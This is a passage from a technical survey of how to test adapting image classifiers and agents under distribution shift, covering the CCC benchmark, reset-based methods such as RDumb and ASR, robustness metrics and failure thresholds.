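Dated data contain changes that nobody would have thought to simulate, but the tester can't control those changes and gets only one order of events. Hospitals protect their patients by reporting the year of admission only to within three years, so the hospital data have just four time points, too few to measure how long a recovery takes. Later data may also be harder for any model, so a falling score doesn't necessarily show that the model has become outdated. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes measures that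 distinguish harder data from an outdated model and applies them to the yearbook and satellite data.

Old datasets are also a problem for testing models trained on large amounts of public data, because the training data may include the test's "future" data. *Impermanent* (2026) avoids this with a live benchmark for time-series forecasting. Models submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, and the benchmark scores them as events unfold. However, a live test takes as long as the period it covers.

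### Three systems to run on the same sequence

A performance curve is hard to interpret on its own. An adapting system with 76% accuracy might have gained a great deal by adapting, or it might have scored higher without adapting. Three comparison systems help tell these cases apart, provided they receive the same inputs in the same order.

The frozen copy shows whether adapting helped. At the end of shift C in the example series, the adapting system is at 76% and the frozen copy at 55%, so adapting has gained 21 points. If the adapting system were below 55%, it would count as collapsed. The frozen copy becomes too easy to beat when a shift is severe. On the hardest stream in Lim and colleagues' experiments, a method called SAR scored 2.0% and did not count as collapsed because the frozen copy scored 1.3%, although both scores are too low for either system to be usable.

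Testers should also compare the whole curves, since a late collapse can be invisible in an average. A system that scores 20 points above the frozen copy for the first half of a run and 20 points below it for the second has the same average as the frozen copy, even though its updates are hurting performance by the end.

A periodically reset copy uses the same adaptation method as the system under test but returns to its original weights at fixed intervals. Comparing the two shows whether it helps to keep what the system learned in earlier intervals. If the copy does as well as the system under test, all the benefit comes from what the method can learn within one interval. In the example, a copy reset at the start of each shift would begin B at 62% and C at 55%, against 66% and 60% for the system under test. If the original data returned, the reset copy would have the advantage.

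The tester should choose the reset interval as carefully as any other setting, using separate data such as corruptions that do not appear in the test. A poorly chosen interval makes the reset copy look worse than it should.

The tester measures a system's gain from adapting against the frozen copy, and uses the freshly trained reference to see how much more it could gain. Under shift C it could gain nothing more, because the reference also scores 76%. Building the reference takes labelled data from every distribution in the sequence, which is easy to get for synthetic corruptions, because the tester already has the labels, but expensive for new hospital records. The reference should have the same architecture as the system under test and enough training data, and the tester should score it on examples it was not trained on. Training it on too few examples would set the attainable level too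 low, and an adapting system might then seem to have nothing more to learn.

### The RDumb study and the discovery of widespread collapse

Press and colleagues studied methods that adapt mainly by making a classifier more confident. For each image, a classifier assigns a probability p_c to every class c. The entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy of a classifier's prediction is zero when all the probability is on one class, and highest when it is spread evenly across the classes. A method called Tent adjusts a small number of the classifier's weights after each batch of images to lower this entropy. It doesn't use correct labels, so it can also make the classifier more confident in wrong answers.

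Later methods are designed to limit the damage. ETA skips images with high entropy and images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights at every step. Researchers had tested several of these methods on the 750,000-image sequence, and they seemed stable there, while Tent collapsed.

Press and colleagues saw two weaknesses in that sequence besides its length. Its changes are all abrupt, and some corruptions are much harder than others, so accuracy rises and falls even for a frozen copy. They built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to address all three weaknesses.

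CCC applies two corruptions to each image, one after the other. To calibrate the benchmark, Press and colleagues divided the severity scale from 0 to 5 into 21 levels, spaced 0.25 apart. They applied every combination of levels, for every ordered pair of corruptions, to 5,000 photographs and recorded how often a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, classified the results correctly. This calibration used more than 463 million images.

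The tester uses the calibration to blend one corruption into another without changing the difficulty much. For example, a stream that moves from motion blur to Gaussian noise starts with blur alone, at a severity where ResNet-50's accuracy is near a chosen target. Each step either weakens the blur or strengthens the noise by 0.25, following the path that keeps average accuracy closest to the target, until only the noise is left. The noise is then blended into a third corruption in the same way. Because the frozen copy's accuracy stays roughly level, a long decline in an adapting system's accuracy is unlikely to come from harder images.

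The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each difficulty has nine runs, which combine three orders of corruptions with three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step). Every run has 7.5 million images made from the same 50,000 photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times on average, with different cropping and corruption.

Press and colleagues also added a deliberately simple method, RDumb, which learns the way ETA does but resets the model to its original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The table shows the mean accuracy, in per cent, of some of the methods they ran on ResNet-50.

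| Method | 750,000-image sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the shorter sequence, ETA scored 43.8% and looked like one of the best methods available. On CCC-Medium it scored 1.1%, far below the 17.3% of a frozen model that never adapted. RDumb, which is ETA with a reset every 1,000 updates, scored 38.9%. EATA was the only earlier method of this kind that stayed above the frozen model on all three CCC levels with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, EATA beat the frozen model on the shorter sequence (44.4% against 40.1%) but fell below it on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%), where RDumb scored 50.2%.

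Press and colleagues concluded that the shorter sequence had ended too soon to reveal collapse. Their ETA figure supports this less clearly than it seems to. If 1.1% is an average over a whole run, ETA cannot have held 40% accuracy for more than about 200,000 images, so it must have collapsed well within the length of the shorter sequence. Something else about CCC, such as its blended corruptions, may have made it collapse sooner. But when Lim and colleagues reran ETA on CCC-Medium, it averaged 19.0% with a wide spread between runs, which would fit a collapse about halfway through, long after the shorter sequence would have ended.

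The two studies also disagree about EATA on CCC-Hard, where Lim and colleagues obtained 0.8% and the other study 8.7%. They agree on RDumb to within about half a point at every level. How soon a method collapses seems to depend on implementation details, which is another reason to test for longer than seems necessary.

A long test can still miss collapse if the images are too easy. Press and colleagues ran Tent on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images.

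To study how collapse happens, they built a model small enough to analyse, in which a classifier draws a line between two clouds of points, one for each class. The shift rotates the clouds slightly and adds noise. With moderate noise, lowering the entropy leads the classifier to a good solution, where it stays. With more noise in a direction that carries little information about the class, the classifier first improves, then moves past the good solution and becomes confident by relying on the noise. The weights also keep growing, but in the full-sized experiment this growth became visible only after accuracy had fallen, too late to serve as a warning.

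The resets work because ETA learns quickly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset every 1,000 updates therefore requires a short period of relearning but prevents damage from building up. The exact interval made little difference, as accuracy on the tuning data was between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval from 500 to 2,000 updates.

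The periodically reset copy is a harder comparison than the frozen copy and needs no new ideas to build, but it does not always score higher. On CCC-Hard with a Swin transformer, another type of vision network, RDumb scored 8.0% and the frozen copy 9.3%. Press and colleagues did not compare their methods with a freshly trained reference. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but we cannot tell from their results how much of the gap between 38.9% and 76% any model could close.

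### Choosing when and where to reset

A reset at a fixed time may come too late to prevent damage, or may discard learning that is still useful. Lim and colleagues measured this loss by comparing RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on CCC-Hard. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points. The model then needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, more than a fifth of the time until the next reset.

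Their alternative, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), resets when the model shows signs of collapse. A collapsing classifier tends to assign nearly every image to a few classes. ASR averages the classifier's raw class scores over a batch, turns the averages into probabilities and computes their entropy. Low entropy means the predictions are concentrated on a few classes. If the entropy falls below its own running average, ASR restores at least half the network's layers, starting from the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to appear first. The further the entropy has fallen, the more layers ASR restores. A penalty then pulls weights that were important for earlier data back towards their remembered values. After a harmful reset, ASR lost an average of 2.5 points and took 32 batches to recover.

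The table gives Lim and colleagues' results on CCC, in per cent, for ROID with each kind of reset. ViT-Tiny is a much smaller vision transformer than ViT-B/16.

| Network | Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Frozen copy | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ROID, no resets | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ROID, periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |
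| ViT-B/16 | Frozen copy | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ROID, no resets | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ROID, periodic resets | 60.6 | 51.7 | 25.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ROID with ASR | 61.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | ROID, periodic resets | 44.9 | 31.6 | 0.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | ROID with ASR | 45.6 | 34.5 | 0.1 |

ASR beat periodic resets on every level with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. With ViT-Tiny, it beat them on the two easier levels, and both versions failed completely on the hardest. The gains on the easier levels are mostly between one and three points. Both the timing and the selection of layers contributed. In a smaller test on ResNet-50, with only one run from each level, ASR averaged 38.3%, compared with 35.9% when Lim and colleagues replaced its timing with the best fixed interval they tried and 35.4% when they made it restore every layer. They tuned ASR's settings on 5% of one CCC-Hard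 run. ASR takes about 60% longer per batch than ROID with periodic resets.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) changes only the timing and strength of the resets. One version resets when the entropy of the predictions is unusually far from its recent average, and another when the predictions differ unusually from past ones. Mishra tested them with ResNet-50 on CCC-Medium, in nine runs of one million images each. The best version, which uses entropy and restores all the weights, averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for periodic resets. Mishra claims a gain of 2 to 3 points in one place and 3 to 5 in another, and the results support the smaller claim.

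The gain depended on how quickly the corruptions changed. It was 5.7 points at the fastest speed, 1.5 at the middle speed and 0.5 at the slowest, so a test at the slowest speed alone would have shown almost no benefit. The gain also depended on the threshold. Mishra tried three values on the same benchmark, and the worst would have given an average gain of about 1.2 points. Versions that moved all the weights part of the way back to their original values did no better on average than periodic resets. This is consistent with Lim and colleagues' finding that partial resets help, because ASR restores some layers completely and leaves the others alone.

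*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), by a third team, repeated some of these comparisons and also found that ASR beat periodic resets on all three levels with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard, however, periodic resets beat ASR. ROID scored 24.0% without resets, 23.5% with periodic resets and 16.0% with ASR. But each run had only 50,000 images, or about 780 updates, so a run that started afresh would have ended before the first periodic reset was due. In Lim and colleagues' full-length runs, ROID without resets averaged 14.3% on this network and level, just below the frozen copy. The short runs may have stopped before ROID had time to collapse, a problem that CCC was made long to avoid.

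On current evidence, ASR beats periodic resets over long runs with ResNet-50, and probably with ViT-B/16, although the full-length results come from ASR's developers. Some methods without resets do better than ASR on milder shifts. Lim and colleagues report that one of these, REM, scored 58.0% on CCC-Medium with ViT-B/16, over four points more than ASR, but only 11.0% on CCC-Hard.

Iftee and colleagues object that even ASR erases knowledge that would be useful when old conditions return. The objection fits full periodic resets, with which ROID's accuracy barely changed over 20 cycles of the same four corruptions. It is less convincing for ASR, whose accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0% over the same cycles, a larger gain than ROID made without resets. Most of ASR's gain remained when Lim and colleagues removed the penalty that recovers earlier knowledge. However, four corruptions in a fixed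 order are a narrow test of memory, and a longer cycle might leave more time for forgetting.

### Whether corruption sequences are too artificial

Yao and colleagues criticise benchmarks that consist of separate, hand-made tasks or artificial variations, because these do not represent how data change over time. CCC removes the sharp boundaries between tasks, but its content is still artificial. Rain may follow fog, but no camera passes from elastic distortion to heavy JPEG compression and then to frost, all at constant difficulty. The differences between kinds of reset are also largest at 1.3% accuracy, a level at which no one would leave a classifier in service.

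Press and colleagues argue that artificial sequences let researchers control difficulty, speed, order and length. Without that control, they could not have distinguished a decline in the model from a change in the images. Dated collections are also too small for some tests. The largest dataset in *Wild-Time* has about two million examples, and the yearbook collection has fewer than 40,000, so neither could supply a run of 7.5 million images. A collapse under artificial corruptions shows that a method can fail, which is useful to know even if real conditions would never produce that exact sequence. Success is weaker evidence, because the method might still fail under changes unlike the corruptions.

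Tests with other images help to show how far the results carry over. Press and colleagues repeated their comparison with 12 corruptions that look more realistic because they take account of the distances between objects in a scene. RDumb came first again, with 45.2% against 43.6% for EATA. Lim and colleagues went further from ImageNet-C by using clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches that people had made for their own purposes. Over 20 cycles, ROID averaged 46.2% without resets, 46.0% with periodic resets and 46.5% with ASR. ETA still fell from 41.2% on the first cycle to 34.2% on the last. Unchecked adaptation thus did damage with these images too, but ASR's advantage over periodic resets was only half a point, compared with nearly seven points on CCC-Hard with ResNet-50.

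## Measuring resistance and the point of failure

The first weekly score after a shift may overstate a system's resistance, because an adapting system can make hundreds of updates during that week. A tester can avoid this by saving a copy of the system when the shift arrives, turning off the copy's updates and scoring it on the new data. In the example, both methods give the same scores, including 60% at the start of shift C.

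A score of 60% after a shift is hard to interpret on its own. The system may resist the shift poorly, it may have performed poorly before the shift, or the new data may be hard for any model. Researchers have proposed several comparisons to tell these explanations apart, but each rules out only some of them.

### Drops and shares

Let a₁ be a system's accuracy before a shift and a₂ its accuracy just after. The absolute drop is a₁ − a₂, and the share retained is a₂/a₁. Neither measure adjusts for how hard the shift is, so a tester can use them to compare two systems only if both face the same shift.

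Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it has the smaller drop (5 points against 14) and retains the larger share of its accuracy (94% against 84%). But the second is still more accurate after the shift, so someone who needed a model only for the shifted data would choose it. A model can also show no drop because it guesses at random both before and after the shift.

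For this reason, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, report each model's error on clean data, its error under the worst of eight simulated sensor faults, and how much that fault degrades its performance. Models can rank differently by clean error than by error under the worst fault. They caution that low degradation is evidence of robustness only to the faults tested.

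A drop is easier to interpret if the tester knows how far performance could fall. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested models that answer questions about images, and found that the models could answer some questions from the text alone. They therefore divide the drop by the accuracy that the image adds:

(accuracy with clean image − accuracy with corrupted image) / (accuracy with clean image − accuracy with no image)

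At 100%, the model scores no better with the corrupted image than with no image. The ratio becomes unstable when images add little to the score. On a set of 532 hard questions, a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 31.5% with images and about 24.4% without. Its average ratio over 133 kinds of corruption was −6.8%, which corresponds to a gain of about half a point from corrupting the images. That gain is smaller than the standard error of a score on 532 questions, which is about 2 points.

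Saxena and colleagues also found that how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. On an easier set of questions, a mild glass blur lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Testers who want to account for a shift's difficulty therefore have to measure it with another model.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure difficulty by the errors of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Let E(s, c) be the tested classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and R(s, c) the reference's error rate on the same images. The corruption error is

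CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ R(s, c)

where the sums run over the five severities in ImageNet-C. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%.

The reference can be any model, and *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves the choice open. As *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out, dividing by a shared reference does not change how models rank on any single corruption. But it can change how they rank on average. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 20% on fog and 60% on noise, and another has 30% and 45%. The second has the lower average error, 37.5% against 40%. If the reference has error rates of 40% on fog and 90% on noise, however, the first has the lower mean corruption error, 58% against 62.5%, because dividing by the reference's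 smaller error on fog gives fog more weight.

A classifier that makes few errors on clean images will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too, even if corruption harms it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative form, which compares increases in error:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [R(s, c) − R(clean)]

ResNet-50's error rate on clean images is 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its lead is smaller on corrupted images, where its errors are 77% of AlexNet's. By the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet family. Most of the apparent progress on corrupted images came from better general accuracy.

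Mean corruption error is still used in 2026, but it no longer tests what it was designed to test in models trained on web images. *LAION-C* (2025) observes that these images already include blur and JPEG compression, so most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to these models. A good score may show only that the training data contained similar corruptions. *LAION-C* replaces the ImageNet-C corruptions with six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models.

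### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues asked how accurate a model should be after a shift, given its accuracy before the shift. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, of which 78 were standard models with no special training for robustness. Every standard model was less accurate on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in the same way as the original, but accuracy on the original set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

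They fitted a curve β to the standard models, so that β(a₁) is the expected accuracy after the shift for a model that scores a₁ before it. The fit is a straight line once both accuracies are converted to log-odds, log(a / (1 − a)). The *effective robustness* of a model is then

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

If standard models with 80% accuracy usually fall to 70%, and those with 90% usually fall to 82%, then the first model in the two-model example would have an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −6 points.

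A model's effective robustness can rise even when the model becomes less accurate, as long as its accuracy after the shift falls less than the curve predicts from its loss of accuracy before the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute *relative robustness*, which is how much an intervention changes a model's accuracy after the shift. Training on deliberately altered images gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of similar video frames. But for ResNet-50 models, relative robustness on that test averaged −8.5 points, so the training made them less accurate on average.

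Few models did well on natural shifts. One trained on about 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, while another trained on 300 million images had −0.2. Resistance to artificial corruptions predicted resistance to natural shifts weakly at best. CLIP, a later model trained on images with captions, had high effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that the number of training examples does not affect effective robustness if their distribution stays the same.

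Researchers still correct for accuracy before the shift when they check claims about robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger classifiers in one family had smaller accuracy drops. But when accuracy before the shift was held constant, the larger models did somewhat worse after it (a partial correlation of −0.36), so size alone did not explain their advantage.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that performance explains 92.4% of the variance in robustness, measured by the consistency of a model's answers. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because a model that is right 95% of the time on each of two versions of the same questions must give the same answer to at least 90% of them. But on one dataset where all the models scored between 95% and 97%, their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%.

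Effective robustness is harder to use outside image classification. Fitting the curve requires many comparable models, which a hospital with one diagnostic system seldom has. The curve also depends on which models count as standard.

### From one shift to a sequence

In the example series, the system's accuracy drops by 20 points under A, 24 under B and 28 under C. The frozen copy scores 70%, 62% and 55% on the same data, so each shift was harder than the last for the version first deployed. The growing drops therefore do not by themselves show that the system is getting weaker. The table gives several measures of the system's first score under each shift, with the frozen copy as the reference for both kinds of corruption error.

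| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from the week before (points) | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Share of the previous week's accuracy retained | 78% | 73% | 68% |
| Lead over the frozen copy (points) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Corruption error | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 86% | 80% |

The first two rows suggest declining resistance, while the other three suggest that it improved or at least held steady after A. The lead over the frozen copy is what Taori and colleagues call relative robustness, with everything the system learned before the shift as the intervention. This lead is a better guide than the drop to whether earlier shifts made the system more resistant, because both versions face the same data. In the example matrix, the lead on C came from learning from A, which raised accuracy on C from 55% to 56%, and then from B, which raised it to 60%.

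Measuring a small lead accurately requires a large sample. If the tester scores the system and the frozen copy on separate samples of 1,000 labelled inputs, the standard error of the lead is about 2 points. A lead of 4 or 5 points would probably be real, but the tester could not tell a 4-point lead from a 5-point one. Scoring both on the same inputs usually reduces the standard error, because the system and the copy tend to get the same inputs wrong.

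The size of each drop in a sequence also depends on its starting point. The drops above start from the system's accuracy on the data it had just been using. If the tester instead starts from its accuracy on the original data, which is 90% at deployment, 84% after A and 78% after B, the drops are 20, 18 and 18 points, and the apparent weakening disappears. But these drops are smaller partly because forgetting has lowered the starting point. A system that forgot more of the original data would have even smaller drops without being any better on the new data.

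The frozen copy measures how hard a shift is for one particular model, but not whether the data have become harder for every model. The freshly trained reference scores 90% under both A and B, so B is less like the original data than A but not intrinsically harder. Under C the reference scores 76%, while the system drops 28 points, from 88% to 60%. Better adaptation could recover 16 of those points, but the other 12 are above what the reference can reach on the new data.

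### Separating an outdated model from harder data

*Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, turns this distinction into three measures for data that change over the years. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. The *temporal transfer ratio* is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The ratio is the old model's accuracy divided by that of a model trained on data from the test period. If the old model scores 60% and the up-to-date one scores 75%, the ratio is 0.8. If the old model does better than the up-to-date one, the ratio is capped at 1.

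The *temporal adaptation score* is the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods, divided by the average for up-to-date models over the same periods. If each shift in the example counts as one period and the freshly trained reference supplies the denominator, the frozen copy scores (70 + 62 + 55) / (90 + 90 + 76), or 73%.

The *stability horizon* is meant to measure how long a model keeps at least a chosen share δ of up-to-date accuracy. Its formula is the largest h for which g(t, t + h) ≥ δ, which can overstate that time if the ratio falls below δ and then recovers. The frozen copy's ratios are 0.78, 0.69 and 0.72, so with δ = 0.7 the formula gives a horizon of three periods, although the model was below δ in the second. A tester who wants to know how long a model stays reliable should stop counting at the first period below δ.

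The *drift horizon* is the time until changes in accuracy add up to more than a limit λ. It starts from S₀ = 0 and adds up the changes, less a small tolerance ε for random variation:

Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

The horizon is the first h for which Sₕ exceeds λ. Iovine and colleagues describe this as the point at which the decline becomes statistically significant, but they choose λ themselves, and the formula includes no significance test. The formula also uses accuracy without dividing it by the up-to-date level, so harder data can push Sₕ above λ even if the model is not outdated. An improvement in accuracy can do the same, because the formula takes an absolute value.

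The measures were tested on two of the *Wild-Time* datasets. The table shows results for four methods on the satellite images, with δ = 0.6 and λ = 0.15. MoCo pairs models designed for streams of data with features learned without labels. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, and Synaptic Intelligence also protects weights that mattered earlier. A-GEM is another method for learning from a sequence.

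| Method | Accuracy, training period | Accuracy, later periods | Adaptation score | Stability horizon (years) | Drift horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 | 6.3 |

MoCo had the highest accuracy on its training period but kept much less of it than fine-tuning did. Their drift horizons are almost equal, but Iovine and colleagues followed each model for only six years and recorded a 7 whenever it had not crossed the threshold by then. Eight of the ten values behind fine-tuning's average of 6.4 are such placeholders, so the average mostly reflects the length of the test. The data therefore do not support the paper's interpretation that the methods share a limit of about six years on adaptation.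 A-GEM has a long horizon because it starts at 16% accuracy and has little to lose.

On the yearbook portraits, MoCo's accuracy around 1970 was about 99% on the training period and 77% later, a gap of 22 points. Its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that up-to-date models averaged about 86% on the later portraits. Harder data would then account for about 13 points of the gap and the outdated model for the other 9.

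This ratio is only as reliable as the up-to-date model used as the reference. The yearbook collection has fewer than 500 portraits a year on average, so a model trained for a given year may fall short of the attainable accuracy. Capping the ratio at 1 then hides the cases in which an older model did better. Each method is also compared with its own up-to-date model, so a method that learns poorly is held to a lower standard. A-GEM and fine-tuning both had an average adaptation score of 96.2% on the portraits, but their average accuracy on later years was 87.2% and 92.4%, respectively. Dividing every method's accuracy by that of the same strong model would have shown this difference.

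### Injecting a novelty into a learning environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Researchers who study how such agents cope with change often let one master a task and then alter the rules, which they call injecting a novelty. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for doing this in simple grid worlds. In the paper's demonstration, an agent trained for 500,000 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and then the researchers changed which key opened the door.

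They measure four things: "resilience", performance after one episode in the changed world, final performance, and the number of steps needed to reach it. Resilience is the trained agent's score in the changed world, with learning switched off, minus a random agent's score. In the demonstration, resilience was 0.0531, and the random agent scored zero. The trained agent scored 0.22 after one episode and levelled off at 0.8 after about 300,000 further steps.

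*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a thesis by Balloch (2024), defines resilience differently, as the agent's best performance before the novelty minus its performance afterwards without adaptation. A higher value is better under the 2022 definition but worse under the 2024 one. If random guessing scored 10% in the example series, the system's resilience to shift A would be 60 points by the 2022 definition and 20 by the 2024 definition. Both definitions measure only resistance, since they exclude recovery.

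The 2022 and 2024 definitions can rank agents differently even after the sign of one is reversed. Suppose one agent falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and another from 0.5 to 0.3, while a random agent scores zero. The first agent is more resilient by the 2022 definition (0.4 against 0.3) but less resilient by the 2024 definition (a loss of 0.5 against 0.2). The 2022 value can also change for reasons unrelated to the trained agent. For example, it falls if the novelty opens a shortcut that raises the random agent's score.

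Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, define "novelty impact" as the success rate before a novelty minus the success rate immediately after. They also measure the success rates before the novelty and after adaptation, the time taken to adapt, and the change in how long the agent needs to finish the task. They tested four agents on crafting a pogo stick, with novelties such as trees suddenly requiring an axe to cut or the crafting table catching fire.

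All four agents succeeded every time before the novelty. When a fence surrounded the trees, the success rates of two agents that combined planning with learning fell by 38 and 41 percentage points, and those of two that only learned fell to zero. The fire reduced all four to zero, so novelty impact could not distinguish them, but the time to adapt could. One of the agents that only learned needed about 127,000 steps, half as many as either planning agent, although Goel and colleagues write that the planning agents adapted faster to every novelty.

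Goel and colleagues define the change in task time as the time before minus the time after, so a positive value should mean that the agent got faster. However, they report positive values for novelties that made the task longer.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played Monopoly while evaluators changed the rules, in an evaluation run for DARPA, the American defence research agency. The evaluation used a different comparison to score the reaction to a novelty, dividing the agent's win rate afterwards by a baseline player's win rate beforehand. Every agent's win rate is divided by the same number, so stronger players score higher whether or not the novelty affected them.

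The Monopoly agent won 76.5% of games before any novelty and 70.5% after easy changes to attributes such as rents. The best competitor won 63.6% before and 62.3% after. If both competitor figures belong to the same team, that team kept 98% of its win rate while the Monopoly agent kept 92%, yet the Monopoly agent had the better reaction score. With some other rule changes, the agent won up to 94.4% of games, perhaps because those changes hurt its opponents.

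### Where to draw the line for failure

None of these measures shows whether a loss is acceptable. A tester can require a fixed level of performance, or a share of the system's earlier performance or of the reference's. The tester can also apply the requirement to each group of inputs separately. The table compares these criteria in three weeks of the example series. For the last row, suppose that a tenth of the inputs come from a minority group on which accuracy is 30 points lower than on the rest.

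| Criterion | Week 3 (80%) | Week 10 (84%) | Week 18 (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% overall | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| At least 90% of accuracy before the shift | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| At least 90% of the freshly trained reference | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| At least 80% in every group | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In week 10 the system comfortably meets the first three criteria but scores only 57% on the minority, compared with 87% on the majority. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes this as a common concern in research on distribution shift, where a strong average can hide poor performance on minority groups.

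A fixed requirement is easiest to justify when the consequences of an error do not depend on the system's history. For example, a wrong diagnosis is no less harmful to a patient because the diagnostic model was worse last year. However, a fixed requirement can miss a large loss in a system that started well above it, and users may notice a problem only after the next shift.

A threshold set as a share of earlier performance detects such losses, but it can fall over a sequence of shifts if it is reset after each one. A system that lost 9% of its current accuracy at each shift and never recovered would go from 90% to 82%, 75% and 68%, yet it would pass every time if the test allowed a 10% loss from the previous level. Setting the threshold as a share of the original accuracy prevents this.

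Saxena and colleagues count a severe failure when a corruption lowers a model's accuracy by more than 10% of its accuracy on clean images. Their results for two models on the 532 hard questions show how much the choice of criterion can matter.

| Result | Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 40.7% | 33.0% |
| Largest drop (points) | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| Corruptions that cause severe failure | 12.8% | 27.1% |
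| Lowest accuracy under any corruption | 26.2% | 23.1% |

Gemma's worst drop is smaller than Qwen's, but Gemma fails severely about twice as often. With a fixed requirement of 25%, Qwen would never fail and Gemma would fail at least once. With a requirement of 35%, Gemma would fail even on clean images. Some of Gemma's severe failures may be due to chance, since a loss of 10% of its accuracy is only about 18 questions.

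A threshold set as a share of the reference's performance can be too lenient for judging whether a system is fit for use. Under shift C, a system that scored only 69% would pass. If a system has failed a fixed requirement, a tester might use this threshold to decide whether the system or the data is to blame.

Applying the requirement to every group protects minorities but needs many more labels. Suppose a system is 85% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the tester has 50 labelled inputs from each. The standard error for each group is about 5 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be around 75%, and the system will seem to fail an 80% requirement that it meets in every group. To avoid this, the tester can collect more labels for the groups that score lowest, or count a failure only when a group's whole confidence interval, adjusted for the number of groups, lies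 below the requirement.

The same problem of averages arises when a system has to be good at several things. Corso and colleagues score models from 0 to 1 on accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, resistance to deliberate attack, the reliability of their stated confidence, and the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs, then average the five scores. A model with 0.95 on four properties and 0.2 on the fifth would average 0.8. Corso and colleagues found the five properties largely independent, so good scores on four are little evidence of a good score on the fifth. Requiring a minimum score for each property would identify a model that is weak on only one.

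## Measuring the speed, extent and cost of recovery

A score below the requirement shows that a system has failed, but not how long the failure lasts, how much performance recovers or how many mistakes users suffer in the meantime. Earthquake engineers developed measures of the same things for hospitals and other services, and researchers who test AI systems have adopted many of them.

### The earthquake engineers' triangle

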